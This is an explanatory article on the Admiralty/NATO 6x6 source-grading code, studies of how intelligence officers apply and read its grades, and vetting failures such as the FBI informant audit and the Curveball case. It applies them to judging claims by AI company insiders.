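# Grading AI Company Insiders as Intelligence Sources

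## What does a source grade such as B2 mean?

Employees of AI companies sometimes make claims about their employer that the employer denies. Suppose an employee says the company skipped a safety test it had promised to run before releasing a model, and a spokesperson says the company ran it. A journalist or regulator who has seen neither the test results nor the internal messages about them still has to decide how much weight to give each statement.

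Much of what intelligence services learn comes from people whose stories they cannot check directly. Their most common tool for grading such reports is the Admiralty code, also called the NATO system, which gives each report a letter and a number. The letter, from A to F, grades how reliable the source is, based on their record. The number, from 1 to 6, grades how likely the report is to be true, given what else the service knows. A grade of B2 means that the source is usually reliable and the report is probably true.

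No intelligence service or watchdog appears to use the code on AI insiders (current or former employees, contractors and board members who speak from inside knowledge) as an established practice. Any grade for an AI insider is therefore an illustration, because it applies published criteria to a case they were not written for. Another person might well give the same insider a grade that differs by a letter or a number.

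### Where the code came from

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code around the start of the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who served in the division during the war, credited it to the division's director, John Godfrey, in his 1977 memoir *Beyond Top Secret U*. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, a modern newsletter article by pangearesearch, dates the code to 1939 and says the director needed a way to mark the quality of the many reports arriving from ships, agents and allied services without writing a long caveat on each.

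The code spread to Britain's allies. A US Army publication used it in 1951, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). The Army's 2006 manual for soldiers who gather information from people, *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (Field Manual 2-22.3), still included it as an appendix. NATO wrote the code into a standardization agreement, STANAG 2511, and into its joint intelligence doctrine so that officers from different member countries could read one another's reports.

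### The two scales

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2016), staff log and sort incoming reports, then evaluate each one and give it a two-character grade. They then look for patterns across reports and work out what they mean. NATO gives only a label for each level. The US Army adds criteria, and Icard's *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) gives a nearly identical set. The table puts NATO's labels beside the Army's criteria, lightly shortened.

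| Grade | Label | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Source reliability** | | |
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competency; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt on any of these points; mostly valid information in the past |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubt on any of these points; some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt on any of these points; some valid information in the past |
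| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competency; a record of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the source |
| **Information credibility** | | |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources confirm it; logical in itself; consistent with other information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | No confirmation; logical in itself; consistent with other information |
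| 3 | Possibly true | No confirmation; reasonably logical; agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtful | No confirmation; possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | No confirmation; not logical in itself; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the report |

The letter reflects both current doubts about a source and their past record. The doubts can concern authenticity (roughly, whether the source is who they claim to be), trustworthiness (whether they are honest) or competency (whether they can observe and understand what they report). So an honest person can get a poor letter. For example, a receptionist who sincerely passes on office rumours about a model's training progress, and has got them wrong before, is a weak source on training.

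Some of these levels are hard to tell apart. C and D both describe a source who has provided valid information, and they differ only in whether there is "doubt" or "significant doubt", which the grader has to judge alone. The definitions of A to D join authenticity, trustworthiness and competency with "or", but E uses "and", so a source at E lacks all three. Taken literally, that excludes a genuine and highly competent employee who lies habitually, though most graders would presumably give that person an E anyway.

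The grader chooses the number by comparing the report's content with everything else on the subject. If an independent source confirms the report, it can get a 1. Otherwise it can get a 2 at best, however well it fits the other information, and the grade gets worse as the fit does. In the invented case, the employee's claim about the skipped test could not get a 1 while the employee was the only person making it.

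### B2, A5, E1 and F6 in plain words

A B2 grade means that the source has a good record, perhaps with a few errors. Nobody has confirmed the report itself, but it makes sense and fits with what the service already knows.

A5 is a valid grade, though it looks contradictory. It means that the source has always been right before, but this report conflicts with other information. The source may have misread a document, or someone may have given them a false one. The source may also be right and the other information wrong, so an A5 report deserves a second look before anyone discards it.

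E1 is the opposite case. The source has a history of bad information, but independent sources confirm the report. A reader can rely on the report because of that confirmation, and the source's own word adds very little.

F6 is a blank on both sides. The grader has no basis for judging the source and none for judging the report.

F and 6 are easy to mistake for the worst grades because they come last on their scales, but they are not. A to E run from best to worst, and F is for a source with no reporting history. Kelly and colleagues point out that the standards imply a grader can judge reliability only for sources the service has used before, so a completely new source gets an F. Icard also includes a source who has been around for a while but has never delivered anything relevant. On a strict reading, a decorated colonel and a confidence trickster would both start at F as new sources, and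 the F would not mean that the grader distrusts either of them.

In the 2003 edition of STANAG 2511, which Kelly and colleagues quote, a 6 likewise covers information that offers "no basis for comparison" with any known behaviour of the target, meaning the person or organization under watch. Doubtful reports get a 4. A true report can still get a 6 if it concerns something that nobody outside has ever seen.

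In practice, the border between 4 ("doubtful") and 6 ("cannot be judged") is blurry, and the kind of claim insiders tend to make can fall on either side. Suppose an employee gives a plausible account of an internal practice that no one has mentioned before. Under the criteria that Icard prints, a 4 is for a report that is possible but has no confirmation and no other information around it, so the employee's claim fits. The Army's version of 4 also requires that the report be "not logical", so this claim, which is logical, doesn't qualify. It can't get a 2 or a 3 either, because there is no other information for it to agree with, so it gets a 6. The choice matters to whoever reads the grade, because "doubtful" counts against the claim, while "cannot be judged" leaves the question open.

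### Why the letter and the number are separate

NATO instructs graders to rate reliability and credibility independently. It explains that a normally impeccable source sometimes passes on something false, and that a true report does not prove its source is completely reliable. The rule is old. Icard finds it in STANAG 2511 and in Field Manual 30-5, a US Army manual numbered under the older system.

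To follow it, a grader would set the letter from the source's file, then set the number without regard to the source, by checking whether anything else supports or contradicts the report.

The rule also helps prevent double counting. Suppose a grader gives a report a 2 mainly because a trusted source sent it. The next reader sees a B and a 2 and takes them as two separate reasons to believe the report, when both come from the source's reputation. Letting a report's content affect the source's grade may do more harm. If graders mark a source down whenever a report sounds wrong, they will also mark down sources who bring surprising but true news, and those are the people a service most needs to hear.

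The letter and the number are less separate than the rule suggests. NATO also tells analysts to consider the source's access to the information, and says that access affects both. In its example, a technician's report on what a weapons system can do carries more weight than one from a casual observer outside the factory. In the skipped-test case, whether the employee worked on the testing team or heard about it over lunch would affect both the letter and the number.

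The two scales are also linked over time, because reports that later prove right or wrong become part of the source's record, which shapes its next letter grade. NATO considers this a benefit because accumulated ratings help staff choose the best source for a particular task. The rule applies only to grading a single report, and even then, trained officers often break it, according to experiments that Icard reviews.

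### The person who grades and the person who reads

The analyst who uses a report is often not the person who graded it. Kelly and colleagues call the grader's job encoding and the analyst's job decoding. The encoder may have met the source, or at least read the file, and has reasons for choosing B and 2. The decoder gets the report and its grade, but not those reasons unless notes come with it.

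A grade can leave out a good deal of information. A "minor doubt" about a source might mean that they may exaggerate or that they may not understand the technical material, and those call for different kinds of caution. "Consistent with other information" might mean that a claim matches many internal documents or a single news article. If the article relied on the same employee, the agreement adds no support, but a reader who sees only the 2 can't tell.

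Neither scale has a separate level for motive. A grader can count it under trustworthiness, but NATO addresses it explicitly only later, at the interpretation stage, when the analyst considers the motivations of the source and of the person or organization in the report. At that stage NATO also warns about deception and advises analysts to seek confirmation of even the most credible information, including reports graded A1. For higher-level intelligence, NATO lets staff omit the two characters, provided that analysts still go through the same evaluation mentally. Under STANAG 2511, reports should also keep fact and interpretation separate, which is harder when a source is warning about the future.

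### Differences between the editions

The scales have kept six letters and six numbers from one document to the next, but the wording of their definitions has changed in ways that could lead to a different grade.

In the 2003 edition of STANAG 2511, the letter reflects past experience with the source. An A source is "tried and trusted", and an E source "has proved unworthy of any confidence", in the phrases that Kelly and colleagues quote. The Army's manual also uses the source's track record, along with doubts about authenticity, trustworthiness and competency. For the number, the 2003 text gives a 5 to information that contradicts earlier reports or departs markedly from the target's established pattern. The second condition would be a problem for some insiders, because companies do change their habits and such a change is often what an insider wants to report. If a company had run its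 promised tests on every earlier model, a claim that it skipped a test this time would break the pattern, and a grader following the 2003 wording could call the claim improbable for that reason alone.

In 2016 NATO issued two doctrines that cover grading. The general one, from February, labels a 1 "Confirmed by other sources", so a lone insider cannot get a 1. The more detailed one, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), was published in June as AJP-2.1. The ratification draft of NATO's *AJP-2.1* labels a 1 "Completely credible", with no mention of a second source. Since the draft has no criteria beside that label, a grader who found a lone insider's story convincing enough might give it a 1.

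The draft also differs in grading the reliability of a "collection capability", a term that covers drones as well as people. It omits experience with the same source's other information, which the February doctrine lists among the bases for a rating. The Army's criteria are more useful for judging people because they at least specify what kind of evidence each level needs.

Public documents don't show whether NATO has changed the scales since then. NATO has replaced the June 2016 edition of AJP-2.1, and the document's public listing shows later editions dated 30 November 2021 and 4 May 2022, both restricted. The 2020 edition of the general doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security*, is also restricted. The older scales are still in circulation. Kelly and colleagues based their 2025 experiments on the 2016 version, and 62% of the 74 Canadian and British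 intelligence analysts in the first experiment said they were familiar with the scales.

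## Do trained officers use the grades as intended?

Mostly they don't, at least in the few experiments published since the 1960s. Officers who assign grades tend to pair a good letter with a good number. Officers who read the same grade can differ widely on how likely the report is to be true.

### The run of B2s

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace published a count of the grades American officers gave to reports in Army field exercises. By Icard's account, 695 reports carried both a letter and a number, and 608 of them (87%) had one of the six matched grades: A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6. B2 accounted for 518. Icard also shows that more than half of the 36 possible grades, including A5 and E1, were never used. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, reviewed the same work and noted that fewer than half of all reports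 had any ratings.

If three quarters of the graded reports are B2s, the grades do little to help an analyst choose between reports. The counts don't show why B2 was so common. The officers may have used it as a safe default, because it expresses confidence without claiming certainty. The exercises may also have produced many plausible reports from decent sources, in which case B2 was often the right grade.

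The matched grades are also weaker evidence of rule-breaking than they look. Sources with good records presumably send in more true reports than sources with bad ones, so the letter and the number would be related across hundreds of reports even if every officer followed NATO's rule to judge them separately.

The F grades are harder to explain that way. A new source can bring a report that fits everything else known on the subject. If an unknown employee said that a company had skipped a safety test, and internal messages supported the claim, it could get an F2. Yet F1 to F5 are all on Icard's list of unused grades. The officers seem to have decided that if they couldn't judge a source, they shouldn't judge its report either.

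Baker and Mace then ran a follow-up with officers on an intelligence course, whose instructors had prepared their own answers. Samet reports that the officers disagreed with the instructors' answers about 15% of the time for reliability and 49% of the time for credibility. They did no better with a flow diagram that led them to a grade through a series of simple questions. Credibility may be harder because the grader has to compare the report with everything else on the subject, while much of the reliability grade comes from the source's record. The 49% measures disagreement with the instructors, whose own judgements may sometimes have been wrong.

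### How 37 captains read the scales

Samet studied what the grades mean to the people who receive them, using 37 US Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course. They attended two sessions two weeks apart. Samet had excluded another 12 captains for giving incoherent answers, so the results probably make the class look slightly better than it was. Sixteen of the 37 had never used the scales before the course. On a quiz about the wording of the definitions, the captains got 64% of the available points, and those with experience got 71%.

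In one task, an enemy was certain to attack one of two camps, and the captains chose between two reports. One report named camp X and had a grade such as A3, while the other named camp Y and had a grade such as C1. In each of 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain relied mainly on the letter in both sessions.

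In another task, a computer fault had supposedly wiped out half of each grade, and the captains had to estimate the probability of each possible missing half. Ten gave all six possibilities the same chance, whatever the surviving half was, and Samet counted them as treating the scales as independent. The other 27 expected the halves to match, with a C going most often with a 3.

Those 27 captains also misread the F, apparently taking it as a mark against the source. When Samet averaged their answers and rescaled them to add up to 100%, a report from an F source had a 40% chance of carrying a 4 or a 5, and only a 20% chance of carrying a 1 or a 2. Readers like these would hold an F against an AI company employee who was speaking out for the first time. More recent experiments by Mandel and colleagues, which Icard reviews, gave results more favorable to new sources. The average probabilities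 for F and 6 fell between those for the good grades and those for the bad ones.

Samet also asked the captains how likely an event was if a report of it had each combined grade from A1 to E5. The table shows their average answers. Samet calls the information credibility scale, which is the number in each grade, "accuracy".

| Source reliability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
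| B | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The captains thought an E1 report about twice as likely to be true as an A5 report. On average, a one-level drop in credibility lowered their estimate by about 15 percentage points, and a one-level drop in reliability lowered it by about 7. Samet also compared each captain's answers for the combined grades with their answers for single letters and numbers, and found that the number influenced 33 of the 37 more than the letter did.

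Relying on the number may be sensible, because Samet asked whether an event would happen and the number is already a judgement about whether the report is true. As Samet points out, a source's reliability is usually just a means of working that out. But if the grader chose the number partly because of the letter, a reader who also adjusts for the letter counts the source's reliability twice. Samet's experiment can't show whether readers would correct for this, because the choice task told the captains to assume that every rating was right.

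The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. The captains mostly agreed on how to rank the 25 grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two of them, but they disagreed about what probability each grade implied. When Samet showed them a 3 ("possibly true") on its own, their answers ranged from 40% to 80%, as they did for a C. They disagreed most about the poorer grades. They could consult the Army's definitions throughout. If two regulators received the skipped-test claim with a 3 attached, one might open an inquiry based on it while the other waited for better evidence.

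The wording of the grades is probably part of the problem. Icard cites an earlier experiment by Johnson in which officers interpreted "improbable" as probabilities ranging from 0 to 70%.

Samet found that individual captains answered fairly consistently from one session to the next. However, Kelly and colleagues describe a comparison of the captains' camp choices with the probabilities they gave. In about a third of cases, the choice and the probabilities either conflicted or did not settle which report was stronger. When Samet asked the captains whether they could make the two judgements independently, 24 of the 37 said no. Even so, more than 80% blamed any problems with the scales on the officers who use them.

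Three years later, Miron, Patten and Halpin gave 40 intelligence reports to 21 trained and 34 untrained Army intelligence personnel. The participants rated each report on 50 scales, including the two standard ones, and the researchers looked at how the ratings were related. According to the Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980), the participants didn't distinguish source reliability from accuracy. They judged the reports on three qualities, which the researchers tentatively labelled accuracy, relevance and directness. In what appear to be results from the same study, Icard reports that credibility accounted for 57% of a message's quality, relevance for 19% and directness for 6%.

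According to Kelly and colleagues, Miron's study also suggests that graders may use a source's reliability as a cue for credibility, but not the other way round. That would be the double counting that NATO's rule should prevent. The participants may have had little choice, though. If a written report contains few clues about its source, a grader has to judge both the source and the content from the same page, and the two ratings will tend to correlate.

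### Are mismatched grades harder to read?

A reader who sees an A5 has to choose between trusting the source and trusting the other evidence, and might choose differently on seeing the same A5 again. Two small experiments that Mandel and colleagues published in 2023 seemed to confirm this. The researchers asked a total of 57 analysts how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate, and later asked them again about the same grade. The two answers agreed better for matched grades such as A1 and E5 than for mismatched ones such as A5 and E1.

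This would matter for AI insiders. If a respected engineer's account contradicted everything else on record, it would get a grade close to A5, and how much weight a reader gave it would depend partly on the reader's mood.

Kelly and colleagues realized that the scoring method could have produced this result by itself. People give A1 very high probabilities and E5 very low ones, and answers near the ends of the scale have little room to differ. Two answers that average 95 can be at most 10 points apart, while two that average 50 can be up to 100 apart. Answers about A5 and E1 tend to fall near the middle, so they could look less consistent even if readers found those grades no more confusing.

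The 2025 experiments used a different scoring rule, which calculates the error in two ways, keeps the larger result and penalizes differences near the ends of the scale slightly more. Kelly and colleagues tested their 74 analysts, and then 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, most of whom had never heard of the grading scales. For each of six grades, participants rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy the information was likely to be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one about trustworthiness.

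The earlier pattern disappeared. Among the analysts, partly matched grades such as A3 produced the least error and fully matched grades the most, with A5 and E1 in between. Among the public, partly matched grades again produced the least error, but the difference was statistically significant only against A5 and E1. When Kelly and colleagues then applied their rule to the 2023 data, the average error was 0.20 for partly matched grades, 0.23 for A5 and E1, and 0.30 for fully matched grades.

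This removes most of the support for the 2023 finding, but it doesn't show that mismatched grades are easy to read. The new rule penalizes extreme answers more heavily, so it may overstate the errors for A1 and E5, which the old rule understated. It is fairer to compare A5 and E1 with C3, a matched grade that also gets answers near the middle. In the 2023 data, C3 had an error of 0.16, against 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and say a proper test would need a larger sample.

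Their experiments also complicate Samet's finding that the number matters more than the letter. The analysts rated E1 information as slightly more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but neither the number nor the letter clearly mattered more in the other pairs, and the public showed no preference on accuracy. The wording of the question mattered more. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, both groups rated A5 above E1. So a newspaper editor who asks "can we trust this?" may get a different answer from one who asks "is this true?", even if the grade is the same.

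Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's results differed because the captains had a plausible report to consider, while the participants in 2025 saw only grades. The change in NATO's label for a 1 may also have contributed. The label the captains saw, "confirmed by other sources", gives a reason to believe even a source graded E, while the newer "completely credible" doesn't.

The analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers, so professional training may have little effect on how people read the grades. But that follows only if the analysts were experts in the code, and many of them didn't report knowing the scales.

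None of these studies checked the grades against what turned out to be true. Samet, Mandel and Kelly asked about imaginary information, so there was nothing to check, and the earlier studies looked at agreement between graders or between scales. A direct test would take a service's old reports, find those whose truth later became clear, and compare how often the 2s, 3s and 4s were true. The code might do quite well on this test, because people can disagree about whether a 3 means 40% or 80% and still grade most true reports above most false ones.

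### Proposed replacements

Samet proposed replacing both halves of the grade with a single probability. The grader would weigh everything available, including the source's record, and give the report a number such as 0.70. The service would still keep each source's reliability on file to help it decide whom to ask and to use as a starting point when it had no other information. Samet also suggested that the service might keep separate records for different kinds of information from the same person. That would suit an AI engineer who knows a lot about how a model was trained but very little about what the board discussed.

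A numerical probability such as 0.70 leaves less room for interpretation than "possibly true", and by 1970 NATO analysts had argued that a numerical scale would work better across languages. Of Samet's captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it.

But a single number doesn't show the grader's reasons. A probability of 0.50 could mean that a trusted source has contradicted the company's documents, or that a stranger has told a plausible story. In the first case the next step is to examine the documents, and in the second it is to find out who the stranger is. Readers also can't tell how much of the number comes from the report and how much from what the grader already believed, which makes it harder to use the report to update their own views.

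Samet also pointed out that graders may be badly calibrated. About 70% of the reports they mark 0.70 should turn out to be true, and graders would need training and feedback to achieve this. Feedback would be scarce for claims about AI companies, because the public may never learn whether a particular test took place.

Icard would keep both dimensions but apply them in a fixed order. The officer starts with the credibility of the content, then adjusts it according to the source's letter, using formal rules that produce a final score. Two officers who agreed on the letter and the number would reach the same final score. Icard chose this order because experiments show that officers already give credibility more weight. But their preference doesn't show that credibility should get more weight, and the experiments in 2025 found the preference much weaker than Samet had.

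Icard's score is also an input to a simpler scheme of nine message types, which combine the truth of the content (true, indeterminate or false) with the honesty of the source (honest, imprecise or dishonest). For example, a false statement from an honest source is misinformation, and a true statement from someone who believes it to be false is a "subjective lie". The labels are clearer than "fairly reliable", and they separate an honest mistake from an attempt to deceive. But applying them takes more knowledge than a grader is likely to have, since grading is needed mainly when the truth of the content is uncertain.

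More strangely, Icard's ranking of the nine types puts misinformation above a subjective lie, because the source of misinformation doesn't mean to mislead anyone. That seems fair as a judgement of people, but a regulator who wants to know whether a company skipped its safety test would be better off with the subjective lie, which is true whatever the employee intended.

Irwin and Mandel's proposals, as Kelly and colleagues describe them, would change less. In 2019 they drew up a list of questions for analysts to ask themselves when they evaluate information. In 2024 they suggested giving the same task to many people and combining the answers. The list might make graders more careful, but Baker and Mace's flow diagram was also a set of questions, and it didn't help. Combining answers looks more promising, because it would even out some of the disagreement that Samet found. It won't correct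 a mistake that all the graders make, such as believing a forged document. It also lets more people see the file, which is risky for an employee whose job title alone could reveal their identity to the company.

British police forces already use a different system, known as 3x5x2. They give the source one of three grades: reliable, untested or not reliable. They give the information one of five grades: known directly to the source, known indirectly and corroborated, known indirectly and not corroborated, unclear how the source knew it, or suspected to be false. They also add one of two handling codes to show the recipient whether conditions apply to sharing the report.

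This is attractive for grading insiders because a member of the testing team who saw that a test never ran would get a different information grade from a colleague who heard about it over lunch, and the reader would see the difference immediately. "Untested" is also harder to mistake for a bad mark than an F at the bottom of a scale.

However, the police system has only one grade for known sources who are generally reliable, so a source with an excellent record gets the same grade as one with a decent record. The grades also reflect little of how well a claim fits other evidence. If the member of the testing team later produced an independent log that confirmed the story, the information grade would stay the same, because "known directly" is already the highest.

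## How is a human source vetted, and how has vetting failed?

A source nobody has checked should be graded F. US government documents call this checking "vetting" or "validation", and it covers both the person and what they report. It aims to ensure that information is accurate, authentic, reliable and free from undisclosed influence, according to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management* (2019). DOJ OIG is the inspector general's office at the US Justice Department, which oversees the FBI.

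### The checks

Vetting starts with identity. According to MacDonald's summary of the US Army's *Human Intelligence Collector Operations*, soldiers should ask even a person they expect to meet only once for basic details such as name, occupation and address, so that someone can vet that person.

The vetter next checks access, because a genuine employee may have been nowhere near the events they describe. In the skipped-test example, a vetter would ask whether the employee worked on the testing team that month and what they saw. If the information came through other people, each of them needs the same check. Even a direct witness's account usually reaches the analyst second-hand, because a case officer (the official who meets the source) has interpreted and sometimes translated it.

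It also matters whether a source volunteered, responded to an approach, or came through an organization with its own aims. By 2004 Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had been wary of exile groups for half a century. The vetter should find out whether such a group coached the source, though an introduction from one doesn't make the source a liar.

A source must also be competent enough to understand what they saw, and so must everyone who passes the information on or assesses it. During the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert insisted that a V-2 on a German test stand could not be a rocket. The expert knew only solid-fuel rockets, which were impracticable at that size, but the V-2 burned liquid fuel.

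A source's motives can include money, asylum, resentment, conscience and the wish to impress. A motive to lie is weak evidence of lying. Heuer points out in *Nosenko* (1987) that most people have the motive, opportunity and means to cheat on their taxes, yet don't. Motive is more useful for deciding what to check. For instance, if a source wants residency, it helps to compare what they said before and after they got it.

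The vetter also looks for outside control. A hostile service may have sent the source, or may be feeding false material to a source who passes it on in good faith.

The last check is the source's record. The vetter lists everything the source has reported and compares it with what later turned out to be true. This takes time, and a new source has no record to check. An agency in a hurry can use a polygraph or give the source a task whose result it can check itself.

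The agency that runs the source usually has to do most of the vetting, because nobody else can reach the source. But someone other than the case officer should assess the results, because the case officer may have spent years winning the source's trust and may depend on the source's reports for their own success.

### What the reader learns about the source

The Admiralty code reduces all these checks to one letter. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, also requires their analysts to describe sources in words. The requirement is in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, better known as Intelligence Community Directive 206. The current version dates from 22 January 2015, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

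The directive requires a "source descriptor", a short account of whatever affects the quality or credibility of a source. It can cover the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, what validation the agency has done, and whether someone may be using the source to deceive. For the skipped-test claim, a descriptor would be more useful to a reader than a grade of F3. It might read: "A member of the testing team who saw a message cancelling the test, is in a pay dispute with the company, and has not reported before."

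Analysts have to take the descriptor from the original report, and if they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. These rules make it harder for a doubt about the source to disappear as the report moves up the hierarchy, but only if the person who met the source wrote the doubt down.

ODNI also encourages, but doesn't require, a "source summary statement" about all the sources behind a paper. It should identify which sources matter most to the main judgements and which ones support or contradict each other. Agencies remove all sourcing information from papers they intend to publish, so the public can't judge how well the sources support the conclusions.

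### Vetting at the FBI

When DOJ OIG audited the FBI's vetting of informants, the FBI had fallen behind on reviewing its long-term sources. Its rules required an annual review of every source, and a deeper review every five years for anyone who had been a source for more than five years in a row. By May 2019, nearly half of these long-term sources were waiting for the deeper review. The FBI had cut its validation staff at headquarters from 213 in 2010 to 29 in 2019. For about a year, one person, trained only on the job, had been responsible for all the long-term reviews.

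The reviews covered only one year of a source's file in depth, even for sources who had been reporting for more than ten years. They also looked at what a source had contributed without checking whether other evidence supported it, so a review could judge a source productive without establishing whether the information was right.

In 2018 the FBI introduced a separate process for its most significant sources, in which field offices chose which of their sources to send for review. Headquarters wrote a validation report on each one, and the field office then decided whether to keep the source. Several officials told DOJ OIG auditors that offices might be holding back their riskiest sources, and one said there was "no doubt" about it. The auditors didn't test the allegation, but they found that field offices had closed 39 of the 718 sources they reviewed and that headquarters had agreed with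 all 679 decisions to keep a source.

A joint committee of FBI and Justice Department officials was more demanding than headquarters. It closed the source or attached a condition, question or recommendation in 33% of the 414 long-term cases it decided between 2016 and 2018. The committee and headquarters reviewed different sets of sources, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but headquarters' 100% approval rate suggests that it wasn't really checking.

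The audit also found that headquarters discouraged its analysts from writing down their conclusions. One analyst could recommend a polygraph to a case officer by phone, but not in the validation report. Officials explained that prosecutors may have to show a source's file to the defence, and some won't call a witness whose file contains something negative. This gave the FBI an incentive to keep negative information out of the file, so a new case officer could take over a source without learning about the previous one's concerns.

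### Curveball

The most damaging modern failure to vet a source involved an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. From early 2000 he told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The BND passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports from him by September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate for policymakers, US agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied mainly on Curveball for their claims about mobile laboratories. Secretary of State Colin Powell used his claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. Investigators later found no sign that the laboratories had ever existed.

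The BND wouldn't let the Americans question him. It said he would refuse to talk to them and spoke no English. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, only one American had ever seen him, and the BND would neither vouch for his information nor share the transcripts of its interviews.

The DIA's human intelligence branch didn't vet him either. It saw its job as passing on the reports and thought validation was up to the analysts. But the analysts had only the reports, so they could check whether the story was consistent, whether the equipment would work and whether satellite images showed buildings where he said they were. His account did well on all three checks, and American contractors confirmed that the design was feasible.

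The analysts were assessing whether Curveball's information was credible, which the Admiralty code grades with a number, and had almost no evidence of whether he was reliable, which it grades with a letter. A competent chemical engineer could have invented a weapons programme and passed all their tests. On a strict reading of the code, Curveball was an F, meaning that his reliability could not be judged. The October estimate instead described him as "credible", by which the analysts apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, though most readers would take the word as a judgement of the man.

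There was no shortage of warnings, as the table shows.

| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The American who met Curveball found that he spoke excellent English and seemed hung over | CIA analysts heard about it informally; CIA supervisors got an email about it on the eve of Powell's speech |
| Early 2001 | The BND said he was "out of control" and it could not find him | The CIA told its own analysts but not those at other agencies |
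| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took | Analysts set it aside and speculated that the wall was temporary and meant to deceive them |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service said some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it believed much of his reporting | Analysts kept their confidence in him |
| Autumn 2002 | A BND representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that he might be a fabricator | The division chief reported it to colleagues, but the BND would not say so officially |
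| 27 January 2003 | A CIA station abroad reported that the BND could not verify his information | Powell used it nine days later |

None of these warnings proved that he was lying. Real defectors can also drink too much and disappear, and the second foreign service was still inclined to believe him. The wall was the best clue, because it concerned something he should have known. The analysts explained it as Iraqi deception, which was itself a bad sign. If Iraq's skill at deception can explain away any missing or contradictory evidence, no satellite image can count against the source.

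At a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002, an operations officer said that nobody had vetted Curveball properly and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. She also noted that he had become less helpful once he no longer needed help with resettlement. The analyst in charge of the subject replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst's view prevailed. A summary of the meeting played down the objections, and written criticism of Curveball generally became milder as it rose through the agency.

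Nobody appears to have told Powell about the doubts, and accounts differ on whether they reached the CIA's leadership. The division chief who had gone to the lunch recalled warning the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, before Powell's speech. McLaughlin didn't remember the conversation and said he would never have allowed the information into the speech if he had heard such doubts.

The division chief had not thought the lunch especially important at the time because he assumed the case against Iraq had plenty of other sources. Readers of the October estimate would have assumed the same, since it attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. But Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the other sources one each. Some of the people who knew about his problems didn't realize how much depended on him, and the people relying on his reports were unaware of those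 problems. A source summary statement of the kind ODNI now encourages would have included both facts.

Curveball's story may also have changed on its way to Washington. Five senior BND officials told Drogin and Goetz of the Los Angeles Times that they had warned the Americans that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. But the American reports placed him at the site of a production run when an accident killed 12 people. The officials had their own reputations to protect, and without the transcripts it is hard to tell who changed what.

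After the invasion, ordinary checks of identity and access exposed him. His former supervisors said their office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed it had begun the secret programme. The supposed designers of the laboratories had never heard of him. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he couldn't explain the wall. Two months later it withdrew his reports. The CIA suspected he had made up the story to get permanent asylum.

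The agencies had no way to interview his supervisors in Baghdad in 2000, but they could have told their readers that no American had questioned him and that nobody had confirmed he had worked where he said.

### A fabricator whose report stayed in use

Another source on mobile laboratories came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, and gave a single report. Vetting worked quickly in his case. The CIA and a foreign service judged him a fabricator soon after his first debriefing in February 2002, and the DIA issued a notice to that effect in May.

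But the DIA didn't withdraw the report or attach the notice to it. An analyst who found the report in the files would see nothing wrong with it unless they remembered the notice and realized it referred to the same man, which wasn't always obvious from the text. By July analysts were using his information again. It appeared in the October estimate and then in Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the sessions where Powell's staff checked the speech, but didn't realize that the information came from that source.

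The DIA later began reissuing a fabricator's old reports with the warning attached, but the agencies still had no way to trace which finished papers had relied on a particular source. A newspaper that discredited one of its AI insiders would face the same difficulty, since other outlets might have repeated the insider's claims without naming the source.

### The British sources

Britain had similar trouble with its sources on Iraq's weapons. A 2004 inquiry led by Lord Butler, a veteran civil servant, reported that checks since the war had cast doubt on a large number of them, according to RFE/RL's summary.

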